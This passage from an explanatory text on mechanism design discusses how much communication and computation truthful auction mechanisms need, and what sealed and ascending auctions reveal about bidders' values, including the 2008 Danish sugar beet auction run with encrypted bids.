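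Fadel and Segal (2009) found that giving agents a reason to be honest increases how much they must communicate at most exponentially. A conversation of *c* yes-or-no answers has fewer than 2ᶜ points at which somebody might have to speak, so the agents can list what they would say at every point in fewer than 2ᶜ answers. From this list, the designer can work out payments that make honesty a best choice, if such payments exist.

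Fadel and Segal left open whether the increase is ever that large when honesty must be an ex post equilibrium. In 2021, Rubinstein and colleagues showed that it can be, using an example with two agents. If the agents are willing to cooperate, they can reach the right decision in a short conversation, but any procedure that makes honesty an ex post equilibrium is exponentially longer. In another two-agent example, a short procedure has an ex post equilibrium, but every procedure with dominant strategies is exponentially longer. Sealing the ascending auction for the painting made honesty dominant and required communicating only three numbers, but in general that improvement can require far more communication.

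A single sealed bid can also require more computation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) gave examples in which moving from one step to several reduces both communication and computation from exponential to linear. They also constructed settings where a designer who uses the best truthful mechanism has to solve an NP-complete problem. An untruthful mechanism can leave this problem to one of the agents. The designer then does as well as under the truthful mechanism if the agent solves it, and strictly better if the agent fails. In the revelation argument, the designer plays each agent's best strategy on its behalf, including lies that the agent would never have worked out alone.

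Even when a single opening bid is enough, finding the best rule for using it may be hard. Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, consider a company that wants to sell a customer one phone now and another in three years. The customer knows what the first is worth but not the second. The company loses nothing by taking one bid now and using it to set a price for each phone, which the customer can accept or refuse when the time comes. Finding the best prices for every possible bid is NP-hard if the company doesn't randomize, but if it does, it can find the best mechanism in polynomial time. These results assume that the company can bind itself to the later price. If it can't, the best mechanism may need at least three rounds of messages before the first sale.

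An agent can often avoid writing out its whole plan. Ben could give a proxy a rule, such as "no route with a ferry", which is much shorter than a list of 1,024 opinions. The designer could also ask the proxy questions only as they come up. The procedure would then have several rounds again, but Ben would have to speak only once.

### What the seller learns

The seller of the painting learns from the sealed bids that Ana would have paid 7. In the ascending auction, the seller learns only that her value is at least 5, since the sale ends when Ben quits. Milgrom and Segal (2020) call this protection *unconditional winner privacy*. The losers aren't protected in this example, since both auctions reveal that Ben's value is 5 and Cleo's is 2.

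Ana may care about revealing that she would have paid up to 7, even if the seller can't change today's price. The seller might have another painting to sell next month, and a dealer who hears her limit knows what to ask for. A promise to ignore her bid in this auction doesn't protect her in either case.

The lone renter reveals less. In the three-day example, pressing one of the four buttons reveals only which schedule the renter prefers, and the owner would have learned almost the same from the daily bids. If a renter takes the van on Monday and Tuesday for 3 and 5, the owner learns by Tuesday that their value is at least 5, instead of on Monday as with the buttons.

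With several bidders, a proxy can hold Ana's number and bid for her in a clock auction. The seller then sees only that she was still bidding at 5. This helps only if the proxy is independent of the seller, which it usually isn't when an auction site bids on its customers' behalf.

Cryptography can replace the independent proxy. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beets in a sealed-bid auction, which Bogetoft and colleagues later described. The farmers didn't want Danisco, the only company that bought their beets, to learn from the bids how profitable their farms were. They encrypted their bids, and three computers jointly computed the market price without decrypting any individual bid. Danisco, the farmers' association and the researchers each ran one of the computers.
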